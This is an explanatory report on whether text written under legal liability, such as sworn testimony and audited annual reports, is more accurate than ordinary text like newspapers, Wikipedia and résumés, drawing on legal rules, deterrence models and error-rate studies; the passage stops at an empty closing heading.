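# Is text written under legal liability more truthful than ordinary text?

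## What legal liability attaches to a statement, and how its truth can be measured

Many documents carry a legal penalty for false statements. In the United States, shareholders can sue a company that overstates its profits in an annual report, a taxpayer signs a return under penalty of perjury, and a witness who lies in court can go to prison. This report calls such text *text under liability*, meaning that a court or agency can punish the author, or an injured person can sue them, specifically because a statement in the text is false or misleading. Most writing carries no such risk, and this report calls it *ordinary text*. For example, someone who gets the height of a mountain wrong in an encyclopedia, or the date of a battle wrong in a newspaper, breaks no law.

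Courts and legal commentators widely assume that speakers will hesitate to lie when they could be held liable for it, though Arbel (2022), in *The Credibility Effect*, a study of defamation law, calls this debatable. The assumption now also has a practical use, because developers of language models must choose training text and could favour documents whose writers had something to lose.

It is hard to test whether legal liability makes text more truthful. The penalties cover far fewer falsehoods than the solemn wording on a form suggests, and they deter only authors who expect to be caught. People also find the most errors where they look hardest. A statement is *accurate* if it matches the facts and *truthful* if its author believes it, so a witness with a bad memory can be truthful but wrong.

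### The main kinds of liability

Under the United States Code's *Perjury* chapter (2024), a person commits perjury by wilfully stating under oath "any material matter which he does not believe to be true". The maximum sentence is normally five years. Since 1976, the law has also covered written declarations signed "under penalty of perjury", even without an oath.

A separate federal law, Section 1001, makes it a crime to lie to the government, and it doesn't require an oath either. According to the Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024), an overview for the US Congress, it also covers false documents and concealing facts that the author had a duty to reveal. The usual maximum is again five years in prison. A company can be fined $500,000, or twice the gain or loss from the offence if that is greater.

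Section 1001 exempts what the parties to a case and their lawyers tell the judge. Defamation law has a similar exemption, an absolute privilege for statements pertinent to a lawsuit, according to CALI's *Introduction to Defamation's Elements at Common Law (Until 1964)*, a law textbook chapter. The main penalties for false statements in lawyers' filings are therefore professional sanctions. A judge can fine a lawyer who signs a filing that has no factual basis, and the bodies that license lawyers, doctors and accountants can suspend or revoke their licenses.

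Securities fraud law covers what companies tell investors. The central American rule, Rule 10b-5(b), forbids "any untrue statement of a material fact" in connection with buying or selling securities. It also forbids omitting a material fact when the omission makes the company's other statements misleading. Private investors and the federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), can both sue over a breach.

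Defamation is the only one of these that regularly applies to ordinary text. A person can sue over a false public statement that harms their reputation. Awards can be large, and Arbel cites a Texas case in which an appeal court upheld one of $13.8 million. But a false sentence about a chemical, a river or a dead king defames nobody, so defamation law doesn't cover most sentences in a newspaper or an encyclopedia.

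### What these rules leave unpunished

The law mostly punishes only *material* falsehoods, those important enough to affect a reasonable reader's decision, so an invented middle name usually has no legal consequence but an invented bank balance does. For perjury and section 1001, the Congressional Research Service gives the test as whether the statement had a "natural tendency to influence" the body that received it. Prosecutors don't have to show that the statement fooled anyone.

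Honest mistakes mostly don't create liability either. Many liability rules require *scienter*, meaning that the author knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. Perjury has an even stricter state-of-mind requirement, which excludes testimony that is false through "confusion, mistake, or faulty memory". Perjury law is therefore aimed at truthfulness, and it improves accuracy only as far as the witness knows the facts. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which governs the registration statement a company files before it sells new securities to the public, is an important exception because a company can owe damages even for an innocent misstatement.

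Opinions have wide protection. The pharmacy company Omnicare stated in a registration statement that it believed its contracts complied with the law, and investors sued after the government alleged otherwise. The Supreme Court held that a "sincere statement of pure opinion" is not an untrue statement of fact, even if the belief later proves wrong (Los Angeles Times, 2015). But an opinion can still mislead if its author hides facts that undercut it. The Court treated misleading omissions as a separate matter and sent the case back to the lower courts (Midpage's summary of *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers Dist. Council Constr. Industry Pension Fund*, 2015). Sales talk such as "the finest service in the industry" is also protected, because courts assume that no sensible buyer relies on it. Many company forecasts fall under a *safe harbor*, a rule that shields certain statements from lawsuits.

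The widest gap is probably silence. *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), a U.S. Supreme Court case, involved a company that owned storage tanks for a heavy fuel oil with a sulphur content near 3%. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a rule capping sulphur in shipping fuel at 0.5% by 2020. The company did not discuss the rule in its public offering documents. When it announced in 2018 that customers were renting less storage, its share price fell 41%. An investor sued under Rule 10b-5(b), and the justices ruled unanimously that a "pure omission" cannot support such a claim, because the company must have said something that the missing fact makes misleading (a half-truth). Section 11 is again broader and covers the omission of facts that a registration statement must contain. The SEC can still enforce its own disclosure rules.

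Witnesses have even more freedom to mislead with true statements. Samuel Bronston, a film producer whose company was in bankruptcy, testified under oath in 1966 about its assets. A lawyer asked whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he said no. When asked whether he ever had, he replied that the company had held an account in Zurich for about six months. That was true, but Bronston had also kept a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years and had drawn more than $180,000 from it. The U.S. Supreme Court threw out his perjury conviction in 1973, reasoning that a witness does not commit perjury "so long as the witness speaks the literal truth", and that the questioner must notice an evasion and ask again. The justices contrasted this with fraud law, which goes much further in penalizing misleading selections of true facts because the speaker chooses what to present.

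Liability therefore attaches to particular statements more than to whole documents. A single annual report can contain an audited revenue figure, an opinion about a lawsuit, a protected forecast and a paragraph of boasting, and each exposes the author to a very different legal risk.

### When a penalty deters a lie

The standard account of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker, in an essay of 1968 reprinted as Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*. On this account people break the law when they expect to do better by breaking it than by spending their time and money in other ways. Becker writes the expected utility of an offence as

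EU = *p* U(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) U(*Y*)

where *p* is the probability of conviction, *Y* the income from the offence, *f* the punishment converted into money, and U the value the offender places on each outcome. For someone indifferent to risk, the value of money is simply the amount, and the expression shrinks to *Y* − *pf*. Write *g* for the gain from a lie and *L* for the penalty, and the rule becomes short: a rational author lies when *g* > *pL*.

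Suppose a false profit figure would bring a company's managers $1 million, and the penalty is $5 million. If the chance of detection is 10%, the expected penalty is $500,000, so the managers still gain $500,000 on average by lying, even though the penalty is five times the gain. If the chance is 33%, which is roughly one estimate of the share of corporate frauds that are ever detected, the expected penalty is $1.65 million and they lose $650,000 on average. They break even at 20%.

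Detection also requires somebody to find the falsehood and then prove in court that the statement was false and, often, that the author knew it. If investigators find half of all lies but can prove knowledge in only a fifth of those, *p* is back at 10%.

In the risk-neutral version of the model, legislators could deter as much by doubling the penalty *L* as by doubling the probability of conviction *p*. Becker notes that people with judicial experience generally think the probability matters more, and quotes one who held that "certainty of detection is far more important than severity of punishment". In the model, this is true only of offenders who like risk. Becker cites early estimates for seven felonies, including robbery and burglary, in which the probability usually did have the larger effect. It is not known whether the same is true of accountants. Becker also suggests that judges and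 juries may become reluctant to convict when the punishment is very harsh, so that raising *L* lowers *p*.

The rule *g* > *pL* describes deliberate lies. Where the law requires scienter, a careless author faces little or no expected penalty and has no legal reason to check the facts. Section 11 also punishes innocent errors, so checking reduces the expected penalty. With the same $5 million penalty and 33% detection rate, a material error carries an expected penalty of $1.65 million. A review that cuts the chance of such an error from 4% to 1% saves 3% of that amount on average, so it is worth buying at any price below $49,500. This incentive to check may matter more for accuracy than deterring liars, since most people who get things wrong are not lying.

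### Why readers might trust a costly statement

Economists call statements that cost nothing to make, whether true or false, *cheap talk*. If sellers gain whenever buyers believe their goods are excellent, and saying so is free, every seller will say so and buyers will learn nothing. A penalty for lying changes this by making the claim cost sellers of bad goods more than sellers of good ones.

Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, models communication in which lying is possible but carries a penalty. A sender knows a quantity *t* between 0 and 1, such as the quality of a product, and wants the receiver to think it is high. If the sender claims a value *x*, the penalty is *k* times an amount that grows faster and faster with the size of the lie, for example *k*(*x* − *t*)². With that formula, the penalty for an exaggeration of 0.2 is four times that for one of 0.1.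 The factor *k* sets the strength of the penalty, which may come from random audits, the labour of faking records or a dislike of lying.

In the equilibria that Kartik studies, almost every sender still exaggerates. Receivers expect this and discount the claims, so a sender who told the truth would be underrated. Receivers can infer a low sender's true value from the size of the claim, but senders near the top cluster at the highest claims available because the scale leaves no room for further inflation. A moderate penalty can therefore make statements informative even though nearly all of them are literally false. As *k* becomes very large, the exaggeration nearly vanishes. Kartik also extends the model to senders who can be vague or stay silent without penalty, an option that the *Bronston* and *Macquarie* rulings leave open.

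Hemel and Porat (2019), in *Free Speech and Cheap Talk*, apply the same idea to defamation. They describe both a "chilling effect", in which fear of lawsuits silences people, and a "warming effect", in which liability makes the statements people still publish more credible. Arbel tested whether ordinary readers reason this way. Two hundred people recruited online read four accusations set in an imaginary state, one each from a newspaper, a social media post, a television report and a blog. Half learned that false accusers there were likely to be sued and pay heavily, and half that they were not. On a scale from 0 to 100, the group told that lawsuits were likely rated the accusations 10.4 points more likely to be true, an increase of 19%. The gap was largest for the television report (66.1 against 52.8) and smallest for the social media post (59.2 against 51.8).

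Because Arbel invented the accusations, the experiment measures trust but not whether that trust is deserved. The participants had also just read an explanation of the law. Outside a laboratory, readers have to know that the penalty is real, and many misunderstand the law. *Perjury by Omission*, a legal commentary, observes that many people expect a perjury charge for withholding part of the "whole truth", although perjury does not cover withholding and the charge is "often threatened but rarely used". Arbel and Mungan (2019), in *The Case Against Expanding Defamation Law*, argue that strict defamation laws make people more inclined to believe the falsehoods that remain. In the model of *Regulating Speech with Bayesian Audiences*, lax law fails to stop frivolous accusations and very strict law deters true ones, so speech is unreliable at both extremes and moderate law often works best.

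### How to count errors

Theory doesn't settle the size of the effect, and measurements of it depend on whether errors are counted per document or per claim. If a company report makes 2,000 factual claims, a magazine article makes 20, and each contains one error, the two are tied when we count documents with errors. But the article's error rate per claim is 5%, a hundred times the report's 0.05%. Neither unit is clearly right. Long reports contain hundreds of claims that nobody would get wrong, such as addresses and dates, which make their error rate per claim look misleadingly low.

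Research on companies often uses the *firm-year*, one company observed for one year. Suppose 50 of 1,000 companies each publish false accounts for three years out of ten. Then 5% of the companies misreported, but only 1.5% of the firm-years (150 out of 10,000) have false accounts. Both figures describe the same conduct, but a careless reader could mistake them for different findings.

Scrutiny also distorts the count. The number of recorded errors is the number that exist multiplied by the *detection rate*, the share that anyone finds. Auditors, regulators and opposing lawyers examine text under liability closely, while most blog posts are never fact-checked. Suppose a class of documents contains 100 errors and readers find 10% of them, so 10 are recorded. A regulator then steps up inspections, which raises the detection rate to 33%, and writers respond by cutting their errors to 60. Now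 about 20 errors are recorded. Recorded errors have doubled while real errors have fallen by 40%, and a researcher who saw only the record would conclude that enforcement had increased errors.

Counting false statements does not detect omissions. A fact-checker who scored Bronston's answers about Swiss banks would find no errors. Liability can even encourage an author to leave things out, because deleting a risky sentence is usually easier than verifying it. The resulting document has fewer errors but tells the reader less. To identify the omissions, a researcher needs a fuller record of the same facts from another source.

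### Matched comparisons

Comparing annual reports with social media posts shows little about the effect of liability, because the two also differ in subject, in the money spent on preparing them, in their writers' training and in how carefully anyone checks them. A *matched comparison* removes many of these differences by using two texts that differ in liability but cover the same facts or come from the same kind of author. For example, a researcher might compare what a drug company tells a regulator about a trial with what a journal article reports about the same trial. Because both texts describe the same trial, a difference in subject is unlikely to explain a discrepancy, and a result that appears in only one text reveals an omission from the other. The researcher can also use the same unit of counting and the same standard of checking for both texts.

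Legal penalties tend to occur together with *third-party verification*, a check against records held by someone other than the author. Even when two texts are matched, a difference in their truthfulness may therefore come more from the check than from the penalty. Comparisons are most useful when only the penalty or only the verification changes, and the best are experiments that assign the change at random. These experiments are rare, but a few can provide stronger evidence than many raw error counts.

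## How often ordinary text is wrong: news, encyclopedias, social media and résumés

To tell whether legal liability improves accuracy, we need to know how often text written without it is wrong. Researchers have measured this for several kinds of ordinary text, but some counted flawed articles and others counted flawed claims. The judges also varied, from subject experts to the writers themselves.

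### Newspapers

Most research on newspaper accuracy follows a method that Mitchell Charnley introduced in 1936. Charnley clipped 1,000 articles from three local American newspapers and asked the people cited in them to look for mistakes. They found some in 46% of the articles.

In the largest survey of this kind, published in 2005, Scott Maier sent 4,800 stories from 14 American newspapers to people cited in them and received 3,287 replies. Respondents reported at least one factual error in 48% of the stories. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) repeated the survey in Europe, where respondents reported factual errors in 60% of 504 Swiss stories and 52% of 154 Italian ones. Only 15% of the Italians replied, so the researchers treat the Italian figure as exploratory. People with a complaint may also be more likely to answer, which would raise all three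 rates.

Most of these errors were small. On a scale from 1 (minor) to 7 (major), the Americans gave the average factual error a 2.8. They reported misquotations in 21% of stories and inaccurate headlines in 15%, but wrong names in only 3% and wrong dates in 2%. They also reported "subjective" errors, statements that were technically correct but misleading. About three in five stories had a factual or subjective error. The most frequent complaint, made about 28% of stories, was that essential information was missing. Because the law mostly punishes material falsehoods, the 48% figure is not comparable to a rate of material misstatements in, say, annual reports.

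The people quoted in a story are not neutral judges of its accuracy. Porlezza and colleagues describe older research in which they were more lenient towards reporters they knew, and in which reporters often insisted that the disputed stories were right. In a 2009 Irish study, the researchers also fact-checked 54 newspaper items themselves and found errors in 29 (54%). The sample is small, but the result suggests that the high error rates in other studies aren't only due to oversensitive interviewees.

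Newspapers rarely correct these errors. In an essay in *Let's Talk* (2009), a Nieman Reports issue on journalism and social media, Maier describes following up 1,220 stories that people cited in them had called factually wrong. The newspapers published corrections for 23 of them, just under 2%. Only about one person in ten had told the newspaper about the error, and the 130 stories that drew complaints led to just four corrections. The number of published corrections is therefore a poor measure of accuracy. When National Public Radio, an American broadcaster, adopted a stricter policy for finding and correcting mistakes, its corrections page gained nearly as many entries in one month as in the previous two years, presumably because it was correcting a larger share of its mistakes.

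Published corrections also over-represent errors that are easy to prove. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) sorted 234 corrections from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. In 200 of them, the mistake was a wrong word or number, such as "per barrel" for "per gallon". Its error types don't include missing information, the fault Maier's respondents reported most often.

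### Encyclopedias

In 2005 the journal Nature compared science articles on the websites of Wikipedia, which volunteers write, and Encyclopaedia Britannica, which employs professional editors. Nature sent 50 pairs of articles to experts without telling them which article came from which encyclopedia, and received 42 usable reviews. The experts found 162 factual errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia (about four per article) and 123 in Britannica (about three per article). Each encyclopedia had four serious errors. One pair, on the chemist Dmitry Mendeleev, accounted for 19 of Wikipedia's errors and 8 of Britannica's. Wikipedia had 32% more errors than Britannica with that pair included and 24% more without it.

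Encyclopaedia Britannica published a rebuttal disputing the results. Some experts were also probably stricter than others. *Nature's Wikipedia and Encyclopedia Britannica Analysis*, a commentary on the data, notes that topics with many errors in one encyclopedia tended to have many in the other (a correlation of 0.574). This may be because some reviewers were picky or because some topics are harder to write about. The modest gap between the encyclopedias is more trustworthy than the number of errors per article, because the same expert read both articles in a pair.

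Defamation law covers some encyclopedia errors, but the threat of a lawsuit does not always keep them out. Nature mentions a Wikipedia article that falsely suggested a former assistant to Senator Robert Kennedy may have been involved in Kennedy's assassination.

Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, drew 700 short factual statements at random from the English Wikipedia. They used CLAIRE, a system built on a language model, to search the rest of the encyclopedia for contradictions. It flagged 44 statements, and human checkers confirmed that 23 were contradicted, or 3.3% of the sample (99% confidence interval 1.6% to 5.0%). In one contradiction the team found, an article said the architect Lúcio Costa was 29 in 1936, but his own article gave a birth date in February 1902, which would make him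 34.

A contradiction means that at least one of two statements is wrong, but the sampled one may be right, so the actual error rate could be lower than 3.3%. It could also be higher, because CLAIRE can miss contradictions and cannot detect an error that appears only once or that every article repeats. Semnani and colleagues also give rates by subject, including 5.6% for mathematics and 17.7% for history. These are hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 3.3%, so they are at best a rough ranking. Many of the contradictions are trivial. In a larger set of 331 that the team collected, 23% were numbers that differed by one, often years.

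The difference between counting flawed claims and counting flawed articles could explain most of the gap between this 3.3% rate and the newspapers' 48%. If each claim independently had a 3.3% chance of a flaw, 49% of 20-claim articles would contain at least one.

### Social media posts about medical tests

A text can also mislead even if every sentence in it is true. *Social Media Posts About Medical Tests With Potential for Overdiagnosis* (Nickel, Moynihan and colleagues, 2025) examined 982 Instagram and TikTok posts about five medical tests, including full-body MRI scans and testosterone tests, that companies and influencers promote to healthy people. All five carry a risk of overdiagnosis, which means finding a condition that would never have caused harm. Of the posts, 87.1% mentioned benefits, 14.7% mentioned harms and 6.1% mentioned overdiagnosis or overuse.

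Only 4.6% of posts about testosterone tests mentioned any harm, compared with 30.5% of posts about blood tests that screen for many cancers at once. But about two thirds of the posts that mentioned the cancer tests' harms also played them down.

Some 68% of the account holders had a financial interest, and their odds of mentioning harms were about a quarter of everyone else's. Among individual influencers, physicians' odds of mentioning harms were about 4.5 times as high as the others'. Physicians know more about the tests and could also lose their licenses, and the study can't separate the two explanations. The researchers chose tests with known problems and took the top search results from accounts with more than 1,000 followers, so the figures don't describe health posts in general. According to Nickel and colleagues, an earlier study found the same problem in newspapers, magazines and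 broadcasts, where only a third of stories about early-detection tests covered potential harms.

### Résumés

People have a reason to exaggerate on their résumés, but former colleagues can spot some of the exaggerations. Guillory and Hancock (2012), in *The Effect of Linkedin on Deception in Resumes*, tested whether making a résumé public reduces lying. They asked 119 college students to apply for a well-paid consulting job with requirements they would struggle to meet, and offered $100 for the résumé that fitted best. They randomly assigned 37 students to write an ordinary résumé, 41 to create a private LinkedIn profile, and 41 to create a public one. Afterwards they revealed the purpose of the experiment and asked the students to point out anything that could create a false belief. About 92% admitted to at least one lie, and the average was 2.87 lies. For example, one student claimed to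 have nine people working for a company but had six.

Students with public profiles did not lie less overall. They told 3.02 lies on average, against 2.78 for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. But their profiles had fewer lies about job responsibilities, which colleagues could expose (0.39 per student against 0.64), and more about interests, which are hard to check (0.37 against 0.10).

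This fits the idea that people move their lies to where they are unlikely to be caught, but the evidence is uneven. Guillory and Hancock also classed lies about abilities and about involvement in activities as checkable, and neither changed significantly. The average total across all three checkable kinds fell only slightly, from about 2.65 lies to 2.47. The drop in lies about responsibilities was statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks for a change in the predicted direction alone. The experiment gives better evidence that publicity increased lies about interests, which were hard to check, than that it reduced checkable lies.

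The students had also just created their profiles, so no former boss was among their contacts. People might lie less on a profile that real colleagues read. The researchers relied on the students to admit their lies, so any lies they hid would lower the counts.

### Why fact-checkers' verdicts are not error rates

Professional fact-checkers rate thousands of public statements, often on a scale of true, mostly true, mixture, mostly false and false (Srba, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals*). These verdicts could be turned into a rate for each politician. An essay series on media accuracy at MediaWell, a social science research site, presents such verdicts as one possible source of accuracy estimates.

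Fact-checkers have little reason to investigate a statement nobody doubts, so their records can overstate how often a politician is wrong. Suppose a politician makes 1,000 checkable statements and 50 (5%) are false. Fact-checkers pick 40 that sound doubtful and find that 25 are false. In the published record, 62.5% of the politician's checked statements are false. Comparing two politicians can also mislead, because fact-checkers may watch one more closely or check only the other's most outrageous statements.

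The Wikipedia research contains a real example of the same effect. In the random sample, 3.3% of statements had a confirmed contradiction. Semnani and colleagues also built a test set for evaluating automatic detectors, and for that purpose they deliberately kept statements that looked suspicious. They began with 89,300 statements, filtered them to 1,880 and ended with 955 after checking for faulty extraction. In this set, 34.7% had a contradiction, about ten times the random rate. (The test set also came from more prominent articles, so the filter may not explain the whole difference.)

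Brautović, Buratović Maštrapa and John (2020), in *Accuracy in Online Media*, followed one story, about a prize for a cheap supermarket whisky, across 107 websites. They found errors in 69% of the versions, which they blamed mainly on the use of secondary sources. They picked the story because they already knew that many outlets had got it wrong, so the figure shows how an error spreads when journalists copy each other but doesn't measure how often online news is wrong.

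### Web text used to train language models

Developers train language models on very large collections of web pages, but direct counts of the false claims in those pages are hard to find. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) describes an AI agent that audits the Slovak part of one such collection, FineWeb2. The agent is instructed to look for systematic faults that recur across documents and make them "wrong, misleading, or unusable", and not to count a single strange document as a finding. An audit like this can expose a whole class of bad pages, but it doesn't estimate what share of ordinary sentences is false.

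Automatic checking is also unreliable without human review. Human checkers rejected almost half of what CLAIRE flagged in the random sample. Iwamoto and colleagues inserted errors into real newspaper articles and asked language models to find the wrong words without looking anything up. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 52% on a measure that combines the share of wrong words found with the share of flagged words that were wrong.

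Wikipedia is a common training text, so the 3.3% figure covers one part of the training data, though probably one of the better-kept parts. Wikipedia's contradictions also spread to other datasets. Researchers use FEVEROUS, a collection of claims, to test fact-checking systems against Wikipedia. Semnani and colleagues found that 7.3% of the FEVEROUS claims labelled as supported conflicted with something elsewhere in the encyclopedia.

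### Correction by readers

No sensible average comes out of these results, because the judges, the units and the kinds of flaw all differ.

| Text | Who judged it | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| American newspapers (Maier's survey) | People cited in the story | Story | 48% had a factual error |
| Science articles (Nature) | Outside experts | Article | About 4 flaws in Wikipedia, 3 in Britannica |
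| English Wikipedia (Semnani and colleagues) | Language model, then people | Claim | At least 3.3% contradicted another claim |
| Posts on medical tests (Nickel and colleagues) | Researchers | Post | 85.3% mentioned no harms |
| Student résumés (Guillory and Hancock) | The writers | Résumé | About 92% contained a lie |

Even if every study measured errors in the same unit, an average for ordinary text would depend mostly on how much of each kind of text it included. Liability would look very effective in a study that compared annual reports with promotional health posts, but might not in one that compared them with Wikipedia.

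Wikipedia's volunteers came fairly close to Britannica's paid editors in accuracy, though they face no general penalty for false statements. This is probably partly because readers who notice a mistake can fix it without persuading the author or proving that the author lied. Open correction therefore works against honest mistakes, which many liability rules leave unpunished. Semnani and colleagues found that many of the contradictions Wikipedia editors had tagged in the past had since disappeared. Newspapers also face no legal penalty for most errors, but they corrected only 2% of the flawed stories that Maier followed, so different penalties can't explain the contrast. Maier adds that newspapers' error rates fall markedly when reporters recheck their work sentence by sentence and when newsrooms hold staff accountable for mistakes. This suggests that employers can enforce some of the care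 that the law does not.

Open correction depends on someone noticing the error and being able to act on it. Of the 107 news sites in the whisky study, only 17 gave readers a way to request a correction. On Wikipedia, noticing the error is harder than fixing it. Eight experienced editors who were looking for contradictions found 64.7% more per hour with CLAIRE's help than with their usual tools. Few readers check obscure pages that closely. Wikipedia's table of the dukes of Châtellerault dated the title 23 years too early, to 1492, the year the duke was born.

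## Audited annual reports: restatements, enforcement and undetected fraud

Wikipedia relies on volunteers to notice its mistakes. Companies whose shares trade on American exchanges have to pay someone to look for theirs.

A company's accountants draft the figures in its annual report, and an outside accounting firm then audits the financial statements. The auditors test only a sample of transactions, confirm balances with banks and customers, and question management's estimates. Their opinion covers only whether the statements are free of material error. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer must also certify that, as far as they know, the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can face up to 20 years in prison. SEC staff review each company's filings at least once every three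 years, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors' work.

Annual reports therefore combine a heavy penalty with heavy checking.

### How often companies correct their accounts

A restatement corrects an error in accounts a company has already published. The law firm Mayer Brown describes two kinds. In a "Big R" restatement, the company or its auditor decides that investors can no longer rely on the earlier accounts, and the company must announce this publicly. In a "little r" restatement, the error was too small to matter in earlier years but would make the current year's accounts materially wrong if it stayed in the books. For example, a company that earns $100 million a year might overstate its profit by $1 million in each of five years, an error of about 1% a year. Taking the whole $5 million out of this year's profit would make this year's figure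 5% too low, so the company corrects the earlier years instead.

Little r restatements are much more common than Big R ones. American public companies issued 5,793 restatements between 2013 and 2022, and 1,352 of them (23%) were Big R.

According to the PCAOB's *Data Points* (2025), about 3% of companies announced a Big R restatement each year from 2005 to 2024. On average, 29% of those companies had changed auditors in the year before the announcement, compared with 11% of all companies. New auditors may find errors the old ones missed, and companies with messy accounts may also be more likely to lose their auditors.

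Restatements of both kinds totaled 391 in 2025, down from 477 in 2024 and the second-lowest total in 20 years, according to Ideagen's *Financial restatements report*. The most common problem was the classification of debt and equity (27% of restatements), followed by the timing or amount of revenue (14%). Many such errors are misreadings of complicated rules, so a restatement is evidence that the accounts were inaccurate but not that anyone lied.

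The number of restatements can also jump when accounting practice changes. Special purpose acquisition companies (SPACs), which raise money from investors and then look for a private business to buy, made more than 1,000 restatements in 2021. Many had issued warrants, which give the holder a right to buy shares later at a set price, and had recorded them as equity. In April 2021 SEC staff said in a statement that some of these warrants were liabilities, and hundreds of SPACs had to restate their accounts for this reason. By 2025 SPAC restatements had dropped to 13. The PCAOB leaves the warrant cases out of its 3% figure.

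*Restatements* (Jenkins, 2025) attributes most of a smaller rise in 2024 to former clients of BF Borgers, an audit firm that the SEC banned from public-company work that year over sham audits. These clients accounted for 41 restatements. The errors were already in their accounts but came to light only after the auditor was gone.

### What Arthur Andersen's collapse revealed

The same thing happened on a much larger scale two decades earlier. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used it in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* to estimate how much fraud normally stays hidden. In late 2001 the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also audited about a fifth of large American public companies, and went out of business the following year. Andersen's clients had to hire new auditors, who were afraid of taking on another Enron. Journalists and short sellers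 (investors who profit when a share price falls) also examined these companies.

The calculation uses the definition of conditional probability. If F means that a company is committing fraud, then

P(F) = P(F and caught) / P(caught | F)

The share of companies that commit fraud equals the share caught divided by the detection rate. Researchers can observe the share caught but normally not the detection rate. Dyck and colleagues estimated the detection rate by assuming that Andersen's clients had committed fraud as often as other companies, and that the new scrutiny exposed all of those clients' fraud.

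Suppose 12% of companies in both groups are committing fraud. Investigators expose all of the fraudulent companies among former Andersen clients, but expose fraud at only 4% of other companies. The normal detection rate is then 4/12, or 0.33. The researchers don't need to know the true rate of fraud in advance, because it equals the rate exposed among former Andersen clients.

Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies. They counted only misconduct that began before November 30, 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Executives hadn't expected Andersen to collapse and couldn't have cleaned up their accounts in anticipation, so the difference between the groups should reflect detection rather than deterrence.

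The estimated detection rate was 0.29 for frauds that auditors exposed, 0.34 for restatements (excluding clerical errors), 0.47 for shareholder lawsuits alleging securities fraud, and 0.52 for SEC accounting cases. Dyck and colleagues pooled the first two to get their best estimate, 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45), because new auditors were best placed to find those kinds of misconduct. On this estimate, about two in three corporate frauds are never detected.

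The share of large companies that misbehave equals the share caught divided by the detection rate. The shares caught are averages for 1998 to 2005.

| Measure of misconduct | Caught in an average year | Detection rate for this measure | Estimated total at that rate | Estimated total at 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholder fraud lawsuits | 3.4% | 0.47 | 7% | 10% |
| SEC accounting cases | 2.6% | 0.52 | 5% | 8% |
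| Restatements, without clerical errors | 13.5% | 0.34 | 40% | 41% |

The study's main finding, in the first row, is that in an average year about 10% of large companies (95% interval 7% to 14%) were doing something that could lead to a fraud claim. These are alleged frauds, because the companies settled the lawsuits and no court ruled on whether anyone had intended to deceive.

The 10% figure also depends on a detection rate taken from auditors' discoveries and restatements. The rate from lawsuits, 0.47, gives an estimate of 7%. Dyck and colleagues don't use that rate, with good reason, because some of the lawsuits concern secrets that a new auditor would be unlikely to find. For example, shareholders sued the auction house Sotheby's for not disclosing that its revenues depended on fixing prices with its rival Christie's. If the extra scrutiny missed cases like this, 0.47 is too high and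 the true share is above 7%, though not necessarily as high as 10%.

The 41% figure covers every misstatement more serious than a clerical slip, and Dyck and colleagues caution that many may be inconsequential. It isn't directly comparable with the PCAOB's 3% because the two use different units. The PCAOB counts a company once, when it announces a Big R restatement. Dyck and colleagues don't limit their count to Big R restatements, and they count firm-years, so a company that corrects four years of accounts at once counts four times.

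### How far to trust the estimate

Dyck and colleagues found that Andersen's clients looked no worse than other companies on any of eight measures of actual or likely misreporting for 1998 to 2000. This suggests that Andersen was not simply a bad auditor with unusually dishonest clients. Earlier researchers had found more aggressive accounting among clients of Andersen's office in Houston, where Enron had its headquarters, but a separate comparison of companies in Texas showed no difference.

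They also repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, after the special scrutiny had faded, and found that investigators caught former Andersen clients about as often as other companies. If the former Andersen clients had been more prone to fraud, they would probably still have been caught more often. And if the scrutiny had only brought forward discoveries that were coming anyway, there should have been fewer frauds left to find.

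The estimate is conservative because it assumes that investigators caught every fraud at former Andersen clients. They almost certainly missed some, partly because about a quarter of the clients kept the same audit partner, who moved with them to a new firm. If investigators caught only 80% of the frauds, the normal detection rate would be about 0.26 instead of 0.33, and the share of companies committing fraud would be 13% instead of 10%. Enron also made auditors and regulators more suspicious of all companies, which narrows the gap in detection between former Andersen clients and other companies and causes the estimate to miss some undetected fraud.

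The normal detection rate could instead be higher than 0.33, because a nervous new auditor might have rejected borderline accounting that it would have accepted from any other client. Some of the extra restatements would then be disagreements about judgment calls. The sample of the clearest cases is also small, with only 21 frauds exposed by auditors.

Dyck and colleagues compare their result with estimates made by other methods, and most of those are higher. A survey of 169 chief financial officers implied that 18% of companies manage their earnings to misrepresent performance. A statistical model based on suspicious patterns in accounts also gave 18%. The highest estimate came from another model, which implied that 73% of chief executives manipulate their accounts and that only 6% of the manipulation is detected. Most misreporting therefore probably goes undetected, but the exact share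 is uncertain.

It's also unclear how well the estimate applies today, because the data come mostly from before Sarbanes-Oxley took full effect, and the law was meant to improve both accuracy and detection. If the detection rate were still 0.33 and applied to Big R restatements, the PCAOB's 3% would imply that about 9% of companies should announce one each year.

A detection rate of one in three is much higher than the 2% of disputed stories that newspapers corrected in Maier's follow-up. The comparison is rough, since most of the newspaper errors were minor and nobody could sue over them. More people look for fraud when more money is at stake. Among smaller companies, which attract lawyers less because they can pay less, the detection rate for shareholder lawsuits was 0.29 instead of 0.47.

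Legal penalties are also only part of what a company risks. Dyck and colleagues cite an estimate that a company loses 25% of its share value when a fraud comes out, almost entirely because investors, customers and suppliers stop trusting it. This deters managers less than the size of the loss suggests, because most of it falls on shareholders. A manager who owns few shares may gain from a lie that costs the company far more than it brings in. When Becker's rule is applied to a manager's decision to lie, *L* should therefore be the manager's own, not the company's.

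### Why fewer cases need not mean fewer violations

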